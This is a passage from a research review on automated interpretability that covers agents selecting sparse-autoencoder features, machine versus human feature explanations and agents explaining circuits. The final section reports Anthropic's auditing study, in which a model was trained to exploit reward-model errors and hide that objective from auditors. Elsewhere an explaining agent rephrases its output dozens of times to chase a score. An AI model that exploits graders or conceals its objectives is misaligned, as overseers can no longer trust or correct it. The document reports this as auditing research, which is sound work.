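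Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible test but misread the result. It compared a Portuguese passage with Spanish and English translations, then submitted a feature that had a higher activation on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). The submission scored 0 on steering and 13.9 overall. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted the candidate that Sol had rejected after the restaurant test, and that feature also scored 0 on steering.

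Agents made similar mistakes elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that represents clinical symptoms. To test whether its candidate responded only to the style of medical records, it wrote a patient history that mentioned no symptoms. The candidate's activation on this text was 70.25, which should have ruled it out, but GLM-5.2 treated the response as negligible in its report. Steering Gemma with this feature made it introduce itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

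Agents sometimes drew the right conclusion from a good control. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 had a candidate feature with an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat. It tested the feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.00 and 24.54. It correctly concluded that the feature responded to the letters "cat" and chose the expert's feature instead. These agents seem to have less trouble designing a test than acting on its result.

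### How far the expert reference can be trusted

The expert's cat feature came from a ready-made steering example on Neuronpedia. For the other concepts, Tan and colleagues used 12 of their own texts to collect candidate features, then checked them on the same 20 texts that later determined the activation score. The agents never saw those 20 texts. The expert's score of 98.92 therefore partly reflects choosing features on the scoring texts, and the true difference from the best agent's 92.91 may be smaller.

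The Portuguese task gives a reason for doubt. The expert's feature activated more strongly on an English description of the Portuguese language (33.67) than on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings (20.96). Claude Opus 4.8 found that a French passage about Brazil activated it even more strongly (45.58). The feature apparently responds to Portuguese-speaking countries or to the language as a topic, as well as to Portuguese text. It still received a perfect activation score, because none of the benchmark's own controls activated it above 13.0. Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each found better controls than the benchmark's, and they lost points for choosing features that passed those controls.

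The rank score depends even more on the expert's choice, because the expert's feature scores 100 by definition. The rank score accounts for 8.6 of the 19.7 points between Kimi K3 and the expert overall. A low rank score does mean that a feature is less prominent, but Sol's result shows that a less prominent feature can be equally selective and steer just as well.

The steering comparison avoids this circularity, but its rules partly favour the agents. The evaluator uses five practice prompts to tune the steering strength for each feature an agent submits, but keeps a fixed strength for the expert's feature. On the real-estate task, Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 chose one of two other features in eight of nine runs, and both features steered more than twice as strongly as the expert's. These features also made between a third and a half of the answers repetitive or incoherent, which the steering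 score does not take into account.

Such successes were rare. On the 13 tasks where every agent chose a different feature from the expert's at least once, those choices averaged only 10 to 20 points on steering, depending on the agent. But the search tool showed only activations and ranks, so no agent could test how well a feature steered before submitting it. If Grok 4.6 could keep the best-steering feature from its three attempts at each task, its score would rise from 31.47 to 46.00, more than halfway to the expert's 57.75. This estimate relies on hindsight, but it suggests that a tool for testing steering would close a good part of the gap.

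## Machine-written explanations compared with human-written ones

In SAEScientist-Bench, the best agents picked somewhat worse features than experts had. It is less clear whether language models also write worse explanations than people. OpenAI's contractors did better than GPT-4 in 2023, but language models have outscored people in most later comparisons. A language model usually scored the explanations, and the human writers worked under very different conditions. Some could run experiments while others only read examples, and only some were trying to get a high score.

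### Early comparisons

OpenAI hired contractors to explain GPT-2 neurons and found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than theirs. Contractors also judged explanations, because a high-scoring explanation may not make sense to people. For example, its wording might help the simulator for reasons no person could follow. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred higher-scoring explanations. They also note that the simulator, GPT-4, had not reached human level, so some good explanations may have scored badly because it misapplied them.

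Atkinson and Feucht describe another early comparison that came out the other way. A fixed pipeline called SASC explained directions in BERT, an older language model. GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each explanation, and the score was

(average activation on the fitting texts − average activation on ordinary text) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations. SASC's explanations scored higher than human ones. However, SASC uses the same language model to write the explanations and the test texts. A model may interpret its own short phrases more reliably than a person's, so this test could favour the machine.

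### A hundred neurons and one expert

Choi and colleagues at Transluce ran a larger test on 100 randomly chosen neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Four experts first described several neurons each. The expert whose descriptions consistently scored higher, a member of the research team, then described all 100. This expert worked from the same high-activation excerpts as the machine explainer, without seeing its descriptions, and could score drafts with the simulator and revise them. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each neuron.

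The machine explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, wrote 25 descriptions per neuron. For each neuron, the researchers took the best-scoring description from the machine and the best-scoring one from the expert, then scored both again on new excerpts. The machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured the machine, but the machine also led when the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B was the simulator. The machine's explanations then averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34, and the machine did better on 65 neurons. This second result is less certain (p = 0.02, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the first), but the machine's relative lead was nearly the same in both tests, at 11% to 12%. The simulator's training therefore does not seem to explain the lead.

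The number of attempts might explain the difference. The machine had about eight times as many attempts as the expert, and the average score of the best description rises quickly over the first few. Limiting both to three attempts would have been a fairer test of skill, although in practice a machine can easily make more.

It is also unclear how much a lead of this size matters to a reader. For one neuron, the machine's explanation, "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with three examples, scored 0.83. The expert's explanation, "terms related to reinforcement learning" with seven examples, scored 0.74. Most people would learn the same thing from both, although the 0.09 difference is larger than the average across the 100 neurons.

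EleutherAI's 2024 comparison with human explanations was smaller. One researcher, Gonçalo Paulo, explained 35 GPT-2 features by hand, while language models explained 350, so the estimate for the human explanations was much less precise. The team warned that people do not always write explanations to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that explanations people find good might need a different measure.

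### Experts who ran experiments

Parkhamchuk and Payne studied this problem more closely in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a supervised research programme on AI alignment. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features with a fixed pipeline. They read its explanations of the first 50 features in one Gemma 2 2B autoencoder and checked them against five criteria. A good explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, take only one or two brief sentences, stay accurate for edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output.

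By these criteria, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described an input pattern when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
- Two were wrong. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings", when it responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were accurate but hard to use. One spent 89 words listing days of the week and time ranges, for a feature that responds to times and dates in formal event announcements.

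The 38% figure depends on demanding criteria and the researchers' judgement. A reader who cared only about the input pattern would pass many of the 19.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write texts to test or break a hypothesis, steer the target model, and save notes for its final explanation. For one feature, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. The word was not enough, and the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence. For another feature, Delphi's explanation was about the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

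For the main comparison, expert interpretability researchers explained features using the tools on Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. They wrote their explanations to meet the five criteria, not to raise a score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the explanations for both Delphi and the agent and did the grading. The table gives the averages for 27 features.

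| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The agent's experiments brought no gain in score over a single attempt by the fixed pipeline, and the experts did far worse than both.

A more exact explanation can score worse. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature is active on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date". This explanation covers two more phrases and identifies which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored only 59%. A careful reader should do at least as well with the expert's explanation, because it fits every passage with "so far" that Delphi's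 fits. Most of the drop must therefore come from how Haiku applied it. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in a detailed explanation confuse the scorer.

In another case, an expert described a feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The description was accurate when the researchers tested it by hand, yet it scored 30.5% on detection, worse than guessing. A third feature makes the model expect a word related to applications. The expert's explanation described this effect and scored 55%, while Delphi's described an input pattern and scored 85.5%. Detection only tests how well an explanation predicts which passages activate a feature, so correctly describing the feature's effect on the next word helps the scorer little.

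The embedding score also suggests that the problem lies in the marking. It measures how similar in meaning an explanation is to each passage, without using a language model as a judge, and the experts' explanations scored only 1.6 points lower than the machine's. This suggests that they contained about as much information on the relevant passages, and that Haiku failed to use it. The near tie does not show that the experts' explanations were better, because the score may be too crude to reflect qualifications.

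Parkhamchuk and Payne instead take the experts' low scores as weak evidence of a ceiling set by the features, many of which have no clean one-sentence explanation. The scores are poor evidence for this, because if all three methods were near a ceiling, the experts should have scored about the same as the machines. The experts were also furthest behind on the easiest features. On five features where one token accounted for at least half of all activation, they averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. On the five most diffuse features, the averages were 59.5% and 74.2%. These groups are tiny, but an expert can surely recognise a feature that mostly responds to one word. Diffuse features may well have a lower ceiling, since even the best explanation for each of the five scored only 76.7% on average.

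Working towards such a score affected how the agent behaved. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. For one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. Steering the target model was meant to identify features with a clear effect on the output, but the agent rarely did it because the results did not help its score. A simple script that tried several strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

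### Two features of an image model

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Google's open model Gemma at interpreting two features from an autoencoder for an image model, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their explanations were missing or very vague, leaving 16. For each feature, participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation, and wrote down what the feature responds to. They then predicted the activation of every square in ten more photographs. Gemma did the same tasks using written captions of the squares instead of the images. Participants took 25 minutes on average.

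Gemma's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that their pipeline is better than people at both explaining and predicting, but the result gives little support for the claim about explaining, because most participants named branches and water correctly, as Gemma did. Much of the difference probably came from the prediction task, in which each person had to mark 320 squares. The participants' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for water.

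Because Gemma and the participants each used only their own explanations, a low score could come from a bad explanation or from careless use of a good one. Swapping the explanations would have distinguished these two causes.

### Better explanations or a favourable scorer

The higher scores of machine-written explanations could mean that language models now explain features better than people do, or that language-model scorers favour the kind of explanation that language models write. Transluce's result is the best evidence for the first reading. Its expert was trying to score well, and the machine-written explanations still scored higher with two different simulators. The explainer came from OpenAI and the simulators from Meta, so no model scored its own explanations.

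The SPAR result supports the second reading, because Haiku scored its own explanations and gave low scores to human ones that held up under manual testing. The experts' aims probably also mattered. Transluce's expert, who could use the score to revise, reached about 90% of the machine's average, while the SPAR experts wrote for accuracy and their explanations scored little better than chance on detection. The two studies used different measures on different targets, but the contrast suggests that people's scores depend heavily on whether they write for the scorer.

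People do not seem to be worse than language models at recognising what a feature responds to. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested this without written explanations. Participants saw several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and had to pick out the one that does not. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time on passages with the highest activations. They mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two largely agreed on which features were easier, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A current model might do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, if people can recognise these patterns about as well as a language model, the low detection scores of the explanations they write more likely come from the wording or from how the scorer reads it.

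*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) also provides evidence that people can use machine-written explanations. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features from a medical search model and rated how likely each feature was to be active on a given passage. Their average rating was correct for 27 of the 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so this result shows how useful the best explanations are, not typical ones.

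*C²R* (2026) checked a machine judge more directly. Three annotators repeated the explaining and judging process for 30 features, and their predictions matched GPT-5 mini's 97.3% of the time. The human and machine scores correlated less closely, at 0.74. A high match rate is easy to reach if most passages are plainly unrelated to the feature. Neither study had the same people use both human-written and machine-written explanations, but crowdworkers in the MAIA study of image neurons saw both. They slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions of synthetic neurons to the human researchers', but for real neurons they picked out the activating photographs more accurately with the researchers' descriptions.

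Language models generally seem to match people at writing a short summary of the texts that activate a feature most, and they do it at far lower cost. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they explain features better than an expert who can experiment. The scores may also depend more on an explanation's form than on who wrote it. A simple test would be to have a language model shorten the experts' explanations without changing their content, then score them again. If the shortened explanation "'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'" scored close to 97.5%, the expert's wording would have been the problem.

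### Tests that could separate the two readings

The most direct test would cross the writers with the readers. People and a language model would each explain the same features, and both groups of readers would use both sets of explanations to predict activations. If S(w, r) is the average score when reader r uses the explanations of writer w, with H for human and M for machine, then the scorer's preference is

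B = [S(M, M) − S(H, M)] − [S(M, H) − S(H, H)]

The first bracket is the machine explanations' lead with a machine reader, and the second is their lead with a human reader. B should be close to zero if machine explanations are simply better, since the two leads would be about equal, and positive if the lead appears only with a machine reader. Choi and colleagues measured only the first bracket, which was 0.06 or 0.04 depending on the simulator. Parkhamchuk and Payne's detection scores also cover only the first bracket, which was 27.1 points for Delphi and 22.9 for the agent. Chiaburu and colleagues measured S(M, M) and S(H, H), so their results cannot separate the writer's effect from the reader's.

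Using a different language model as the judge is easier but tests less. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each write descriptions and then judge the other's. This prevents a model from grading its own explanations, but it would not reveal a preference that all language models share, such as one for short descriptions without qualifications.

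Human readers should not know who wrote an explanation. This kind of blinding is practical. In the DAFI study, Liu and colleagues had two researchers rate explanations without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. The main demand is on people's time. At the pace of Chiaburu and colleagues' participants, one person would need about 21 hours to explain and predict 100 features.

The comparison also depends on the choice of test passages. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores each explanation on 14 passages. Ten of these are random, so they seldom contain near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 harder passages per feature, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. An expert who has worked out when a feature does and doesn't activate should have a larger advantage on these harder passages.

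Some features do not respond consistently to the pattern they seem to represent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined 62 machine-written texts that should have activated a feature but did not. Annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that had activated the feature. A sensible explanation of such a feature makes wrong predictions because the feature is unreliable. A fair comparison would need to identify these features first, because they would otherwise lower the scores of both human-written and machine-written explanations and hide real differences between them.

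Another approach is to measure whether an explanation helps with a later task. A person or agent could see only the descriptions, choose which neurons or features to change, and then try to correct a fault in the model. The test would measure the share of faults corrected and the amount of other behaviour disturbed, without anyone having to judge the wording. It could also show whether qualifications in an explanation are useful. In pilot work with their own descriptions, Choi and colleagues found that steering benefits from knowing the related contexts where a neuron is not relevant, and that some behaviours depend on weaker activations. The SPAR experts included such details in their explanations and received lower scores as a result.

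## Agents that explain circuits

To explain a whole behaviour, researchers locate the circuit responsible and then work out what each of its components does. They automated the search for circuits several years ago, but interpreting the components still takes a lot of human time. Since 2026, several groups have tried to have agents do it.

### Locating a circuit and explaining it

The standard example is the indirect-object circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The version of the GPT-2 Small circuit that Haklay and colleagues use has 18 attention heads in six groups:

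- Three duplicate-token heads respond at the second "John" and record where the first one was.
- Two previous-token heads store information about the first "John" at the word after it.
- Four induction heads use that stored information as a second signal that "John" is a repeat.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use these signals to steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John".
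- Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and make it the likely next word.
- Two negative name movers push the other way, perhaps to limit overconfident errors.

A method that locates circuits returns only a list of components, such as "layer 9, head 9". Explaining the circuit means finding out what each component does, for example that this head is a name mover.

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (2023) locates circuits by testing the connections between components and removing those that have little effect on the output. Later methods estimate these effects from gradients, which is much faster. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to remove connections. The agent also found circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on.

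Progress on explanation has been slower. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate one attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to a single output. Their fixed pipeline has GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into groups, for about five cents per small graph. They tested it on 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model being studied completes by first recalling Texas. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases, but on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

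*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine and human descriptions of eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit, scoring them by correlation, as in OpenAI's pipeline. The machine and a human expert scored about the same at describing which input words matter to a group (0.774 and 0.779). The machine scored higher at describing which answers the group promotes (0.812 against 0.648), although its scores are the best of 20 attempts. The labels also passed a causal check. When the researchers ablated the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin".

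These pipelines work well when a part of the circuit represents a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The role of an S-inhibition head is harder to infer from examples, because the head works by changing what other heads attend to.

One response is to use simpler labels that a program can compute. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) locates and labels components at the same time, using only two labels. A component is "functional" if it substantially changes how similar the tokens' representations are to one another, and "passthrough" if it mostly preserves those similarities. These labels work for any task, but they put name movers and negative name movers, which have opposite effects, in the same class. Agents aim to produce fuller descriptions, like those human researchers write.

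### An agent on six published circuits

The table lists the six published circuits on which Haklay and colleagues tested their Claude Opus 4.1 agent.

| Task | Example and expected answer | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | the same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
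| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" → O | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | "… a blue pencil … What color is the pencil?" → blue | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the" → apple | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

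The agent studied one component at a time, using attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities. After the agent had described every component, Claude sorted the descriptions into groups without running further experiments. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones. Across three runs per circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls.

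The baseline was a one-shot prompt that asked the same model, Claude, to describe the component. Claude was given only the results of running the same tools on ten of the task's prompts, with patching between randomly chosen pairs. Both systems often agreed with the published accounts, but neither did so consistently. The agent chose its own experiments but did only about as well as the baseline.

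This marking scheme may be too coarse to reveal a gain. GPT-5 only had to choose among two to seven published descriptions, so a vague description could match as well as a precise one. For the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the MLPs and the other contains all the attention heads, so an agent could sort the components correctly by type alone.

### Problems with the published answers

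Sometimes the agent disagreed with a published label because the label was doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label describes a real tendency, and the head may behave more regularly on the original task. Still, an agent that reported the inconsistency would score lower when graded against the published label, even though its answer would be more accurate.

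The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. Its published account labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. In a check on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of them. For one head, the logit lens's top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of examples.

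Marking only the final answer also ignores how the agent reached it. While studying head 9 in layer 9, the agent replaced the people in the prompts with companies and other non-human entities. It concluded that the head works only for human names, a limit missing from the published description. The one-shot prompt could not have produced this finding, but the agent got no credit for it. A correct description based on a bad experiment would not lose marks either.

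### Memory of the published findings

The agent might also have memorized the published answer, as Claude Opus 4.1 had for the indirect-object circuit. It correctly listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number. It also listed all the duplicate-token heads but added two that are not in the published group. GPT-5, which did the grading, also recalled parts of the circuit.

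The agent's reports gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, although one from the one-shot system used the phrase "name mover". Both systems still made mistakes on this circuit, so they were not simply copying the published account.

A separate difficulty is that a model can guess the algorithm without studying any component. Claude reported that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, yet it outlined an algorithm broadly like the published one. There are few sensible ways to look up what is in a box, and a model with knowledge of the interpretability literature can propose one.

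To see how much the systems relied on their experiments, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the results for the indirect-object task. Each tool returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

where α runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and the shuffled result has the same numbers in random order. A system that worked purely from memory would do equally well at any α. In fact, both systems lost a good deal of accuracy once α exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence.

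Below α = 0.7 they lost very little. They may have filled the gaps from memory, or the evidence may still have been readable. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the correct name. At α = 0.6, that name keeps about 0.35, while the shuffled result adds about 0.52 to a random word. On a single prompt the random word looks more important. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the random word changes while the correct name recurs, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. The test therefore rules out pure recitation but cannot show how much memory helped. The same uncertainty affects any comparison of scores over time that uses well-known circuits.

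### Swapping weights to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A head has two sets of weights, one that determines where it attends (KQ) and one that determines what it writes to the running total (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

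dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities move after the swap and is zero if they stay the same. They calculated these distances from 40 examples per task.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

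(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is near 1 for a head that clearly belongs in its group and negative for one that is closer to another. The table gives the average over heads, and for the two systems also over runs, for the five circuits that consist entirely of attention heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
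| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems scored better than random grouping but usually worse than the human researchers. The agent scored higher than the one-shot prompt on two circuits and slightly lower on three. This is stronger evidence that autonomy did not help here than the matching test provides, because this score does not depend on the published labels.

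The measure agrees only partly with the published accounts. On four circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to be closer to the experts' groupings (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74), but on the Pythia circuit there was almost no relation. The measure also does not assess the descriptions, so a system could group the heads perfectly and misdescribe every group. And two heads in different layers might do the same job on different kinds of input, so swapping them would do damage even though they belong in the same group.

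### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided disputed labels by starting from short programs compiled into networks. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers. Earlier researchers had trained these to carry out the same steps as the compiled networks, in known components but with more natural-looking weights. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the programs and labelled each with a description and one of five roles:

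- an indicator detects a property of one token
- an aggregator summarises many positions, for example by counting
- a router moves content from one position to another
- a mapper transforms each position separately
- a combiner merges two or more signals

They left out the indirect-object task because a model might remember it.

One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head in the second layer averages these marks.

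The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it causally. It writes its own code for the observations and the tests. If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in all. It receives the list of five roles only after it has studied every component.

HyVE observed that the first-layer MLP's output for "x" was very different from its outputs for other tokens, which were nearly identical to one another. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it patched the MLP's output for another token into the position of an "x", and the model behaved almost exactly as if the "x" were not there. The reverse patch, from an "x" to another token, worked equally well.

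The attention head was harder. HyVE correctly described it as computing a running fraction but added that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens. In fact it attends equally to all t tokens so far, which gives

(1/t) × (number of "x" tokens)

If the head attended only to the "x" tokens, it would average a list of ones and always output 1. One plan for testing the head was to ablate it and measure the damage. That would show that the head matters, but the damage would be much the same whichever tokens the head attended to.

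### Results by backbone

The table shows HyVE's results with four backbones. Two language models scored each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. The last row gives human ratings of HyVE's test plans for only 17 components, where 2 means the plan fully tests the hypothesis.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
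|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct component role | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component description (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. All the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and all the other components are MLPs. Labeling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be correct for 104 of the 163 components (64%). The best backbone scores 15 percentage points higher than that, and Qwen scores only 3 points higher.

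The task scores also reflect more than what HyVE learned from the circuit, because it had examples of the model's inputs and outputs and instructions to trust them over its findings if the two conflicted. The quality of the component descriptions is probably the best measure of circuit explanation here, and it never exceeded 0.59.

The three stronger backbones had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. On the 17 components, their hypotheses followed fully from their observations 94% of the time, compared with 41% for Qwen. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but nearly half of its code failed, so many of its hypotheses remained unresolved. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. Common coding errors included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the interpretability library, and not accounting for the start marker that the model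 adds before the first token. Better software tools might fix many of these errors, but they would not fix tests that cannot distinguish between two explanations.

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its tests, so that the first hypothesis became the final one. Accuracy on the whole task fell by 14 points with Gemini and 10 with Claude, but by only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Testing seems to help most when the underlying model can carry it out reliably.

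Without a prescribed loop, an agent may not test its claims. On a subset of 31 tasks, Claude Code and HyVE ran on the same Claude model and each described 77% of the tasks correctly. But Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model under study. HyVE did better on the roles and descriptions of individual components.

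### Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on an ordinary language model by applying it to a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to complete sums of the form "A+B+C=". The original analysis of the circuit appeared after the backbone models' reported training cut-offs, so they are less likely to have memorised it. The researchers worked out the roles of ten components through their own experiments. Five attention heads carry the three numbers to the final token, and one MLP builds features that the sum depends on. The other four look important but are not needed. For example, the last MLP strongly promotes the correct answer according to the logit lens, but removing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

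Human annotators rated Claude's descriptions as correct for eight components and partly correct for two. GPT-5.4's descriptions were correct for six, partly correct for three and wrong for one. Gemini, which had scored highest on whole tasks in the benchmark, was correct for one, partly correct for two and wrong for seven. It often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component caused the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the backbones, but Gemini's result shows that an agent that scores well on a benchmark may do poorly on a real model.

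A failed test led Claude to a better explanation of one head. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first proposed that it was the main carrier of C, but removing it did not lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup and removed it together with the two other heads that carry C, and accuracy fell sharply. In the researchers' own experiments, removing the head after the other two were disabled reduced accuracy from 41% to 12%.

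### Where the loop breaks, and whether autonomy helps

Haklay and colleagues are mainly concerned with scoring, because comparing an agent's explanation with published answers can reward memorisation and penalise correct disagreement. Khan and colleagues removed much of that problem and found that agents often fail to test their hypotheses properly. Both problems can exist, but code errors cannot explain why Haklay and colleagues' agent failed to beat the one-shot prompt, because it called ready-made tools and did not have to write code for its experiments.

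The studies also compare different things. Haklay and colleagues' one-shot prompt already included patching results, so their comparison tests whether an agent gains from choosing its own experiments. Khan and colleagues removed all the causal evidence when they removed HyVE's tests. The resulting drop shows that causal evidence helps, but a standard set of patching experiments might have helped as much as HyVE's own tests.

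The backup head in Llama is the best evidence in either study that agents benefit from choosing their own experiments. Its role appears only when other heads are also disabled, so a standard set of single ablations would have missed it. Agents may therefore gain the most from this autonomy on circuits with many backups. Comparing them with a one-shot prompt that contains a fixed set of causal results, on both AgenticInterpBench and the Llama circuit, would show how often choosing the experiments makes a difference.

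## Auditing agents and the hidden-objective game

An auditing agent must find out which of a model's behaviours, if any, come from an undesired objective. It often has only the model to work from, whereas an agent that explains a circuit starts with a known behaviour and a list of components. Anthropic first built its best-known test of auditing skill for human researchers, then gave the same test to agents.

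### Training a model to exploit its graders

Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of their answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that seeks high scores from reward models even when those scores are mistaken. To create it, the researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on machine-written documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

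The researchers tested the model on the other five errors and on new ones introduced only at test time. It generally did whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including things it had never been trained to do. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believes they earn high scores, so this generalisation is good evidence that the model has a single objective and not just 47 separate habits.

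At first the model readily disclosed that its goal was high scores, which would have made an audit too easy. The researchers therefore also trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures.

### Four human teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had none. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours that shared it. To win, a team had to state that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models, and identify the 52 errors.

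Of the four teams, only the three with training data won. Conversations with the model revealed many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model's only explanation was that the chocolate added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors also wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, as private notes about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued these notes by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

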